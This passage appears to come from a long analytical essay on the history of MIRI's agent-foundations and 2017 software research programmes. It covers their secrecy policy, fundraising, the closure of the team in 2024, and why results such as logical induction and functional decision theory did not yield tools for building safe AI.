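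The 2018 grades are the lowest in the table, but they are hard to compare with the rest because Garrabrant graded only published work, and MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected when he made his forecasts. MIRI called the published results "interesting (though not groundbreaking)" and warned that the grades did not represent its view of overall progress. In one of the better results, Eisenstat found that a Bayesian reasoner could solve one of the problems that had led researchers to non-Bayesian tools such as logical induction. Garrabrant gave this a 2 and counted it towards 2017. MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

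The people who awarded these grades also led the research, and outside reviewers were less impressed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had its technical advisers examine five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best from 2015 and 2016. It then gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". During the question session, MIRI's staff acknowledged that the reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to logical induction. They also said that Open Philanthropy's research advisers doubted whether logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection would matter for safety. MIRI graded progress within each area and assumed that the area was important, so its grades could not resolve that doubt.

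### A programme that engineers could join

By the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But because they might have less time, they wanted research that could go faster.

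Agent foundations research was hard to speed up. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had previously known how to do this only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and that new recruits' taste in problems had to match the existing researchers' very closely. The new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. Soares thought it also gave researchers clearer signs of where to go next, so they didn't need to agree so closely at the start.

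MIRI could now pay for engineers as well. It raised more than $5.8 million in 2017, over two and a half times its 2016 total, with about 42 per cent in cryptocurrency. In its end-of-year appeal, MIRI (2017) said it wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It warned donors not to expect immediate success, because "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

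The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had started work on a predecessor around 2015. MIRI publicly described only a few broad themes of the work.

The programme's most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation to replace gradient descent. Gradient descent produces a network that does well on its training task, but nobody designs the procedure that the network follows. MIRI expected that an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made great progress on making such systems robust. It wanted a different method, as widely applicable as gradient descent, whose products people could understand and direct from the start. The method did not have to match machine learning in speed or convenience, and Soares said it would not be classifying pictures of cats any time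 soon. He knew that there were many shallow or foolish ways to attempt this, but believed that MIRI's approach had a chance.

Another theme was making parts of cognition transparent. Early AI researchers wrote symbolic programs whose rules a person could read, whereas a neural network spreads its knowledge over many numbers that mean little individually. MIRI wanted to find parts of thinking that people could recognise as thinking, without going back to symbolic programs or ignoring the processes beneath the level of symbols.

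MIRI also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously put into a computational environment. Soares hoped the research would clarify questions such as whether there is a way, without loopholes, to put an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

The engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that builds programs out of mathematical functions. A Haskell programmer can give each function a type, which specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns, and the computer checks that the types fit together before the program runs. Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks. In its stronger forms, a type can specify that a function returns a list exactly as long as the one it received, and any program that passes the check is certain to behave that way. This suited MIRI, which wanted to reason about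 a system before trusting it. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, who wanted to create languages that were efficient and allowed strong formal guarantees. Soares considered that goal very ambitious.

Soares called the software programme "quite contiguous" with MIRI's agent-foundations work, and said that people who weren't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by this either. Both programmes aimed at deconfusion. The engineers were supposed to build software that tested the researchers' intuitions, so that mistaken ideas would show up sooner than they do on a whiteboard.

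### Private by default

From early 2017 MIRI published less and less of its research. In 2018 it described its policy as "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because releasing them would have a specific safety benefit.

One reason was the time publication took. Soares had said in 2016 that MIRI spent too long that year writing up results and proposals. He also doubted that half-finished ideas would help anyone else much. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

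Another reason was that a theory of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI. Soares pointed to probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat but was central to discovering the methods that can. He accepted that this danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone.

This worry also hindered the research. MIRI's researchers noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions confidential. The new policy let them develop an idea and discuss it with colleagues before considering whether it was safe to publish.

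Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, it would get less criticism and help from scientists elsewhere, and it would no longer speed up other people's work by sharing its own. Donors would have less to judge it by. Secrecy also brought social strains and practical chores. MIRI meant to offset the recruitment problem and was not very worried about no longer speeding up others' work, but Soares thought it would probably suffer the remaining drawbacks in full.

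According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), the campaign at the end of 2019 raised about $601,000 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other causes. MIRI could not tell how much these concerns contributed to the drop, compared with other possible explanations, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in tax law and the lack of any gift above $100,000. Large funders continued to support MIRI, and Open Philanthropy alone provided $4.38 million in 2020.

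### From "steady" to "largely failed"

MIRI's first reports on the new programme were positive. In its review of 2018, it called progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though much slower than it would have liked. It blamed the slow pace partly on the usual difficulties of developing software.

By December 2019 the research team was about to reach 20 people, and MIRI's yearly spending had risen from about $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million. In that month's appeal, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but felt steady. He described researchers staring at an obstacle for hours, realising that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and then understanding it more clearly. For example, they might notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and precedence, was the right tool for three problems that had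 looked unrelated.

Soares was nevertheless disappointed. He had expected exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment by then, but had spent the time getting less confused and fixing his frameworks. He still thought such results would come "reasonably soon".

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project to find new foundations for alignable AI had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI scaled the work back. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to different experiments.

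Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. A better team might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI's execution was at fault, but not if the theory was wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

Speed was also a factor in the decision. Soares believed that the field had to succeed before AGI arrived, and that a project too slow to meet that deadline was not worth continuing, even if it might eventually work. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the other people's proposals they had seen, and said that whatever they tried next would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere.

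The verdict applied to the programme that began in 2017. MIRI likewise said in its newsletter that it was scaling back the research it had described in 2018. Agent-foundations research had continued in parallel, and its public results in 2020 included Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Some readers took the announcement to mean that agent foundations had ended, and Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, later stressed to them that the two programmes were distinct. The agent-foundations team continued until 2024.

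MIRI had called the new work contiguous with the old, however, so a flaw in the new work's theory might have come from ideas that the two programmes shared. It might equally have come from something the 2017 programme added, such as a particular proposal for replacing gradient descent. Outsiders cannot tell which, because MIRI published neither the proposals nor the experiments that tested them.

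The same gap makes it impossible to check MIRI's earlier reports of progress. Soares's evidence in 2019 was mainly that he felt less confused each week, and this feeling did not predict how the project would stand twelve months later. The researchers may have learned a good deal that was true but not enough to build with, or they may have been refining a mistaken theory. Published theorems would have let other mathematicians look for mistakes. Outsiders also cannot judge whether MIRI's fear of speeding up AI was reasonable, because that depends on how well the unpublished methods worked.

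Some of the missing work may also belong to agent foundations. In its 2018 fundraising appeal, MIRI described several of its recent public results as "relatively small" compared with Soares's tiling result, which was unpublished and is therefore left out of the public grades for 2018.

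## What MIRI's leaders and researchers said when they stopped

Soares's verdict of December 2020 covered only the software programme. Over the next four years MIRI's leaders lost hope in most of its other technical research, and in June 2024 they closed the Agent Foundations team. They said they closed it because its results would probably come too late, and did not claim that the theorems were wrong.

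### Yudkowsky in 2021 and 2022

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AGI in an online chat with invited participants, most of whom stayed anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, on 11 November. One participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he could decide for all of them. He first answered that he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. His best suggestion was to prepare for a "miracle", a surprise that made the problem easier than he believed. He had a few ideas to try in machine learning, but they needed sizeable private projects staffed by people he could trust, and he didn't know how to set one up.

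He thought little of most other safety research because, in his view, almost everybody avoided the hard central problems and chose projects that were sure to produce a publishable paper. He respected Paul Christiano for looking for foundational ideas but thought the ideas were all wrong. He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was working towards something important but would achieve too little, too late, and MIRI's leaders later said much the same about their own team.

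Yudkowsky wrote in a post for April Fools' Day 2022 that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He proposed that people judge their work by how much it multiplied humanity's odds of survival, even if the odds stayed tiny. By that measure, raising the chance from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as raising it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

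By this standard he did not regret MIRI's work. If nobody had tried, he wrote, people would have faced the end wondering whether a serious effort might have been enough. He thought MIRI could have picked easier problems, but that progress on them would have been an illusion. He also thought some people now understood why training a system to appear friendly would not make it stay friendly once it became far more capable. This is a claim of deconfusion, though the point is closer to the argument about learned optimisation than to any of MIRI's theorems.

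Because of the date, readers weren't sure how much of the post was serious. A colleague replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved, that only the title and one passage were jokes, and that not all of MIRI's researchers thought success was extremely unlikely. Five of them had answered a survey about a year earlier, and their estimates of the risk from AI were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five answers are too few to show which view was typical.

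Soares's low hopes in 2022 can't all have come from disappointment with MIRI's research. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, he gave only a 5 per cent chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, then less so when the political situation got worse and some of the key people there came to impress him less.

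In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that MIRI published in 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people were not on course to solve the difficulties he listed in time, and that the first critical attempt had to work. He did not claim that any of them would be impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

Yudkowsky took an example from the history of neural networks, in which each unit passes its input through a simple function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They discovered, tested and popularised the ReLU only much later, though it simply replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Yudkowsky thought alignment might have equally simple solutions that a textbook from the future would list. Without that textbook, he expected people to make their first critical attempt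 with inferior methods, comparable to the sigmoid.

This argument applies whether or not a research programme is on the right track. Even a correct theory of logical counterfactuals would not help in building the first dangerous system if the theory came after it.

MIRI still funded work it thought unlikely to succeed. Some time after *AGI Ruin* appeared, a staff member explained that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment and used two thresholds instead. If an unfunded idea offered even a little hope, MIRI would make sure that somebody funded it. If an idea offered significant hope, MIRI would commit all its resources to it, as it had with the software programme in 2017. Several ideas passed the lower threshold, but none passed the higher one. MIRI's own researchers followed whatever directions they thought best, without needing Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval. By then, agent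 foundations was one of several projects that MIRI supported despite thinking them unlikely to succeed.

### Policy ahead of research

Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in 2023 and published an account of its new strategy in January 2024. He wrote that humanity understood far less about how to align smarter-than-human systems than it would probably need to, and that researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was necessary. He thought most of the field was working on matters unrelated to the central difficulties, or on versions of the problem that assumed them away.

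Bourgon was judging how far the field as a whole had come towards solving the problem, and did not grade agent foundations separately. Even excellent mathematics could count as little progress by this measure. He reported that in 2021 and 2022 MIRI had supported its Agent Foundations team and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, while its leaders looked for something more promising.

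Policy had come to look better by comparison because MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had predicted, which made it more plausible to them that developers could reach AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Meanwhile, Bourgon had attended a United States Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

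He thought the new strategy, policy work, was also very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. MIRI could therefore have prioritized policy over research even if nobody's opinion of the research had changed, although the leaders' opinion of it had fallen too.

A note to the update reported that Soares and Yudkowsky both held a more radical view, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to make people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to these more capable successors.

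This does not obviously fit with *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky allowed that ordinary human scientists might succeed in a hundred years. One difference is that he also assumed they would have unlimited attempts. An international halt to AI development could give researchers the hundred years, but it would not let them survive a failed first attempt and try again. If the lack of a second attempt is the obstacle, theorists need more time and also need to be right the first time.

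One MIRI staff member dissented in another note. The dissenter agreed that communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was comparatively better at research and should keep a substantial focus on it. They saw a particular shortage of strong technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. They expected to achieve more by persuading the companies and building agreement among researchers than by seeking major regulation in the next one to three years.

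The dissenter defended research at MIRI, but not the existing agenda. They wanted MIRI to hire more staff for empirical work and concentrate on questions such as how regulators could measure safety. They expected experience from agent foundations to help produce theoretical frameworks for such questions.

Less than six months before the Agent Foundations team ended, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team.

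### Why the team closed

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI systems improved quickly, they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and they turned to other priorities.

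The senior leaders considered at least two ways to keep the team. They could change what it worked on, or make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, as MIRI had done with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Under fiscal sponsorship, MIRI would provide the legal and financial home, and the team would spend only money given specifically for its work. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense. The newsletter doesn't explain why the leaders rejected the alternatives. It praises the team for "stellar work" and for making a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces.

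The strength of the argument from time depends on how much time was left. In 2021 Soares had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85 per cent, which is compatible with a wide range of dates. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on how many years remained until AGI, using a public forecasting site's definition. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering as high as 52. Nine years was slightly less than agent foundations had already taken without producing a method for building a safe system. Anyone who expected progress to continue at the same pace over the next nine years had good reason to think that the work would not be finished.

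That forecast could be wrong for two reasons. Mathematical progress is uneven, as the unexpected jump in Vingean reflection in 2016 had shown. The deadline could also move, because MIRI was campaigning for governments to halt AI development. Bourgon had said that research was unlikely to produce results in time if policy failed to give the field longer, and a successful campaign would do that.

One reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not at least sponsor research that somebody would need to do during it. Even if the plan was for more intelligent people to solve alignment later, the reader argued, MIRI would presumably want to give them as much useful work as possible.

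Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects whether or not their value depended on a pause. But its leaders did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though Bensinger thought it was better for the world that such research existed. His answer suggests that lack of time was not the leaders' only doubt, because if it had been, it would have been natural to preserve the research for a pause. He did not say what the other doubts were.

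### The researchers after MIRI

Abram Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) a little over a month after he lost his job. He said MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. Discussions about that decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had not found funding, so he invited readers to support him through monthly subscriptions. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest tier then available to earn a salary.

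Demski planned to make tiling his main subject and to continue with deconfusion more broadly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him it would be better to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He thought the main thing holding back AI safety was still confusion about basic concepts, such as human values. The leaders of MIRI, his former employer, thought too little time remained for this kind of research, but Demski thought the field could not get far without it. He was also interested in using current AI systems to speed up safety research, which, if it worked, would make the shortage of time a weaker objection.

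He was more critical of MIRI's secrecy than of its choice of problems. He accepted that some research should be private, roughly where it might help somebody build dangerous capabilities. But highly secretive work at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The idea had always been that if the researchers found something good enough, "something would happen", but he had never been clear what. He also believed that private research was significantly slower because it got less feedback, though some at MIRI thought the opposite. He now planned to publish more and hold many of his research calls in public.

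If Demski is right about the feedback, MIRI's policy contributed to the slow progress that its leaders later gave as their reason for stopping. This is hard to test, because nobody can compare the private work with what the same people would have done in public. But Demski worked on both published and private research, so his impression is some evidence.

The team did not find a new organisation to host them as a group. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the world would need people with the team's skills if AI systems became able to help with alignment research. After talking to the team, he decided not to publish it. He thought the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas. He spent several weeks helping them look for a sponsor.

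The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a new organisation, applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only a relatively small amount. Its organisers then expected that most people would have to apply for funding individually. Demski later obtained funding and continued his work on tiling.

### A failed project or a slam dunk?

Jessica Taylor, who worked on reflective oracles at MIRI and led its 2016 machine learning agenda, wrote later in 2024 that the agent-foundations agenda was now "unambiguously a failed project". She did not blame MIRI for failing to build a friendly AI, because she thought that goal was so ambitious that failing to reach it tells us little.

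Taylor judged the research against Yudkowsky's aim of "executable philosophy": a philosophical analysis should be precise enough to use in writing a program, and researchers should be able to reach adequate answers within years or decades. Yudkowsky had begun with formal ideas such as Bayes' rule, expected utility and Solomonoff's predictor, and hoped to extend them into a complete account of how to reason and act. MIRI recruited mathematicians and computer scientists, including Taylor, to fill the gaps through agent-foundations research. She counted logical induction as progress, but wrote that the researchers had not come close to completing the account.

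Taylor had expected failure since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive. She added that others, including Wei Dai, had concluded even earlier that a small technical team could not complete the philosophy. She offered three possible explanations without choosing firmly between them:

- A complete formal account of good reasoning may be impossible. The writer David Chapman holds that people need judgement to decide when and how to apply a formal system, and that no further formal system can replace this judgement.
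- Yudkowsky's starting point may have been mostly right, and MIRI's plan of hiring technically gifted people to finish the job may have been what failed.
- The starting point may have been wrong, in which case the work needs a different philosophy.

She thought it was too early to announce a replacement. Better concepts of agency might come from people who try to understand deep learning systems, or from people who read older philosophers such as Kant.

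One reader replied that about ten people cannot reliably do groundbreaking work in about ten years, and that MIRI had done far better than expected of such a team. Another agreed that MIRI's programme had failed, but thought the underlying approach was probably right, though incomplete. People have been trying to explain the world mathematically for far longer than ten years, and one organisation's failure to close every open problem is little evidence about whether they can succeed.

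Taylor's verdict accurately describes MIRI's project, which ended with most of its central problems unsolved. Closing the team showed that its sponsors no longer expected useful answers in time, which they had already said, but it added no evidence about whether those problems can be solved.

In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, and that it had since turned to raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. This summary leaves out MIRI's early changes of course. By 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

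That September, Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Their argument implies that no research so far, including their own, had brought understanding close to the level they considered safe. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the appeal raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds. That was 56 per cent of the target but, by MIRI's account, its best fundraising result ever.

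During the appeal, a forum commenter asked which of MIRI's past projects had been great successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had achieved their goals and that the goals were valuable. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, gave his personal opinion, stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky, Soares or Bourgon. He called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He said it had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become foundational to broader discussions of agency in AI.

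He contrasted it with a research push in 2020 and 2021, which he described as an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea. He considered that push the right bet, but it had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear from his dates whether it was the last part of the software programme or something that followed it.

Sabien did not say which of the team's ideas had become foundational or who was using them. His claim is compatible with Taylor's, because she was asking whether MIRI had completed what it set out to do, while he was judging whether the team had been worth supporting and whether others had taken up its ideas. If those ideas changed how people discuss agency, that would count as successful deconfusion, but it wouldn't show that anyone can use them to build a safer system.

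He concluded from MIRI's record that smaller and clearer projects worked out more often than larger or vaguer ones, and that a project had a chance only if somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owned it. He did not apply this to the Agent Foundations team, but it fits what happened there. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, and once they lost confidence in it, praise from colleagues was not enough to keep it at MIRI.

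## Why the results did not help build a safe system

MIRI's leaders said they closed the Agent Foundations team because its results would probably come too late. That doesn't explain why about ten years of sound theorems had produced nothing that people building AI systems could use. Several explanations are possible, and the main results differ enough that comparing them can test those explanations.

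| Result | What it assumes | What it constructs | Confusion it removed | What a builder would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | An agent with a known goal and a known rule for acting on proofs or probabilities | Agents that approve successors like themselves, under strong conditions | Why a reasoner that relies on proof cannot simply trust a copy of itself | A way to find the goal and the rule inside a trained system |
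| Reflective oracles | An oracle that all the agents share and no program can compute exactly | Equally powerful agents that can predict one another | How an ideal reasoner can have its equals among its hypotheses | Known limits on the error of an unfinished prediction |
| Logical induction | Unlimited running time | Prices for mathematical claims that no polynomial-time trader can exploit | What a sensible guess about an unproved claim could be | A fast method with known errors, and a rule for decisions |
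| Functional decision theory (FDT) | A diagram of everything that depends on the agent's decision | A rule for choosing when others can predict the choice | Which links between a choice and the world an agent might count | A method for drawing the diagram |
| Embedded agency | An agent smaller than its world and made of the same stuff | A map of open problems, with some new formalisms | How much standard models rely on an agent outside its world | Solutions to those problems, and a way to find the agent in a network |

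### Would a faster computer have helped?

Builders have reason enough not to use logical inductors or reflective oracles. A logical inductor takes far too long to run, and no program can compute a complete reflective oracle exactly. Their guarantees hold only in the limit, so nobody could say how wrong their answers would be at a given time.

The need for unlimited computing power is a poor explanation for why the other results did not help. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) can solve Newcomb's problem with two lines of arithmetic once it has a diagram of what depends on its decision. Garrabrant's example of inferring which of two bits came first fits on a page. Andrew Critch's programs use proofs to cooperate and don't need unlimited computing power, but they must be able to read each other's code.

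An impractical method can also be useful. Shannon's perfect chess player was impossible to build, but a program that searches six moves ahead is a cut-down version of it, and its makers can test how well it plays by having it play games. One could also cut down a logical inductor by giving its traders less computing time, but one can't tell from the theorems how much less accurate it would be by a particular date.

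Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call a theory precise if people can build on it through at least two further levels of abstraction, and imprecise if it supports one at most. Their possible example of a precise theory comes from economics, where researchers tried to get from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions. For logical induction, the next level might be a fast approximation, and the one after that an AI system that relies on it. The theorems are exact, but nobody seems to have extended their guarantees to even the first of these levels.

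### Systems that nobody designed

MIRI's theorems assume an agent whose parts are known. To apply a tiling theorem, for example, a builder has to know what the agent values and how it chooses. This is also what the builder most needs to find out about a system trained by gradient descent. Training produces a large collection of numbers that perform a task well, but the builder cannot read a utility function or a decision rule off them.

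This explanation applies to all five results, including logical induction. Most of what logical induction adds to ordinary probability theory concerns the long run, which no finite test can check. A builder can check whether a language model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, but ordinary probability theory already requires that.

The research also drew little on experiments. *Agent foundations*, written by a researcher in the field, describes reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, without ever feeling that the next step was to run an experiment. The powerful agents the theory concerns don't exist yet, and would be too dangerous to experiment on if they did. This is a reasonable way to do mathematics, but it gives theorists few chances to discover that their concepts don't fit the systems people are building.

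MIRI knew about the mismatch. Around 2018 Paul Christiano evidently argued that agent foundations could help with the central problems mainly if builders gave up large-scale machine learning. MIRI's side replied that Soares expected an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, to combine ordinary machine learning with parts that looked quite different. The theory would have been most useful for those parts. MIRI's 2017 software programme was supposed to find a replacement for gradient descent, and when it largely failed, the theory lost its most direct way of being used in a real system.

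In reply to a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, a defender of MIRI later described the problem as having two layers. The first would exist even if people designed an AI by hand. The system might change its goals as it learned to think better, and its search for hypotheses might introduce systematic errors. Agent foundations was meant to provide enough understanding to solve these problems by careful design. Deep learning adds a second layer, because a trained system may acquire goals that nobody chose. On this account, the original problems are still real, and deep learning makes the theory harder to use.

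### The diamond machine again

A builder with unlimited computing power who designs every part of the system by hand would face neither of the obstacles discussed so far. That builder could attempt the task Soares set in 2015 of programming a machine to make as much diamond as possible.

A logical inductor could supply the machine's beliefs about what its models imply, and a reflective oracle could let it predict other machines of the same kind. To choose a plan under FDT, the machine must then compare the possible outputs of its decision function. This comparison requires the missing diagram, which the logical inductor's conditional probabilities cannot supply.

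The builder also has to specify the goal, and nobody knows how to make "carbon atom" keep its meaning when the machine revises its model of physics. A tiling theorem might show that the machine's successors would keep the original goal, but this is little help to a builder who cannot specify that goal. Human values would be much harder to specify than diamond, and the builder of a real system would also want the system to accept correction.

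In roughly a decade, MIRI found impractical solutions for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and for modelling agents as capable as the modeller, but none for choosing actions or specifying goals. These gaps matter more than the lack of computing power, because they would stop someone from building a safe system even with the unlimited computing power that MIRI assumed to make the problem easier.

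### "They're not supposed to"

In a 2018 update, Nate Soares had already answered the complaint that builders don't use these theories. He wrote that "they're not supposed to", because the aim was deconfusion. He also apologised for the papers he had written for academic publication, which he thought explained poorly what he had been confused about. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could just report that they were a little less confused about something.

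Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2016, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote. He expected that any technique people could adapt for a safe AI would have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. His example was causal models, whose central idea is much simpler than the theorems Judea Pearl proved about them. He expected that the complicated parts of MIRI's results would not carry over to real systems, and that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough that people could see they were open.

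This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses logical induction because the algorithm is slow. But MIRI also wanted its understanding to reach AGI developers before they built AGI, in time for rigorous safety engineering. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Today's leading systems are trained networks, so by his reasoning engineering use matters a great deal if AGI is near.

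The answer also leaves open when a simple core should have appeared and what would show that none was coming. It is a good reason not to expect tools from the first few theorems, but it becomes weaker as the years pass.

One researcher has since proposed separating agent foundations from alignment more completely. In this view, the two are connected because people who worried about alignment founded the field and still hope it will help, but the research itself should ask what agents are, not try to answer directly how to make AI beneficial. The theorems could then serve their purpose without being useful in engineering, but funders who want safer AI would have less reason to pay for them.

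### Four arguments for the research

Rice and Manheim found that people who argued about highly reliable agent design often had different claims in mind. They identified four, which they called incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. Under the last three, this work is also the most important kind of safety research, and nobody can align a smarter-than-human AI without it.

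Incidental utility is the modest claim that the research teaches people something relevant to safety. Wei Dai thought that decision theory could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures, though he did not compare it with other research. MIRI's record does not refute this argument, since the five-and-ten problem and the procrastination paradox both show how a plausible design can go wrong.

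A common objection to agent-foundations research is that it might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. AI developers don't use the results, which is some evidence that the research hasn't done much harm of this kind, but also that it hasn't done much good.

According to the deconfusion argument, a better understanding of minds and agency makes safety problems easier to avoid, detect and fix, even without a precise theory. MIRI showed that it could remove confusions, but not that doing so makes any AI system safer. The researcher Rohin Shah doubted that it would, because too many steps separate an imprecise theory from a real system. Another critic, Richard Ngo, suggested in 2020 that people might become less confused about minds in other ways, such as through machine learning or cognitive psychology. Nobody has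 yet shown how to align a system far more capable than people, so the claim that this requires deconfusion remains untested.

Precise specification has held up worst. This is the claim that researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its operators understand how it reasons. Abram Demski expected that people would eventually be able to do this. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that success in AI would require enough mastery of rationality to build a rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". The diamond machine shows how far MIRI still was from such a theory, even if computing power were unlimited.

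MIRI's failure to find a precise specification in ten years doesn't prove that none exists. Critics of precise specification had two different objections. Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain imprecise, and Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning were messy. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy thought that even a precise theory might not help with real systems. Logical induction is one case that supports Dewey's objection more than the other, because MIRI found an exact theory for part of the problem and builders still could not use it.

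The prediction argument requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including an opaque network. Precise specification requires one advanced system that people can understand, whereas prediction requires a theory that covers every advanced system. Rice and Manheim compare this difference to the one between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who works on such a theory, compared what he wanted to statistical mechanics. In principle, people could calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they cannot predict much of interest about large systems that way.

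People who train networks would like to have this theory most, but Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had used it to defend the agenda, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. None of the five results was meant to predict an arbitrary trained system, so their lack of use is weak evidence about whether such a theory is possible.

Justifying this research as the top priority also requires believing that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and MIRI's own results cannot show that. Rice and Manheim reported broad agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once. Including agent foundations among them requires only that it have some chance of helping.

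### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy had raised the question of whether the research was useful in 2016, when it was deciding whether to fund MIRI. According to Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), it asked four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess recent papers. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) begins with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on describing a proof assistant's logic inside itself, which one outside reviewer and two internal ones assessed.

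According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers doubted that the agenda would do much for safety. They agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) within 20 years. That period runs until 2036, but this outcome looks more plausible now than it did in 2016.

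Soares called the reviews "a very valuable record" of how experts responded to MIRI's papers, but MIRI thought external review didn't suit some of them. One staff member had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that outside reviewers had an 8 per cent chance of calling one of the results good on its own, and a 20 per cent chance for another. MIRI also said Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper it submitted that was written mainly for an academic audience, the 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem.

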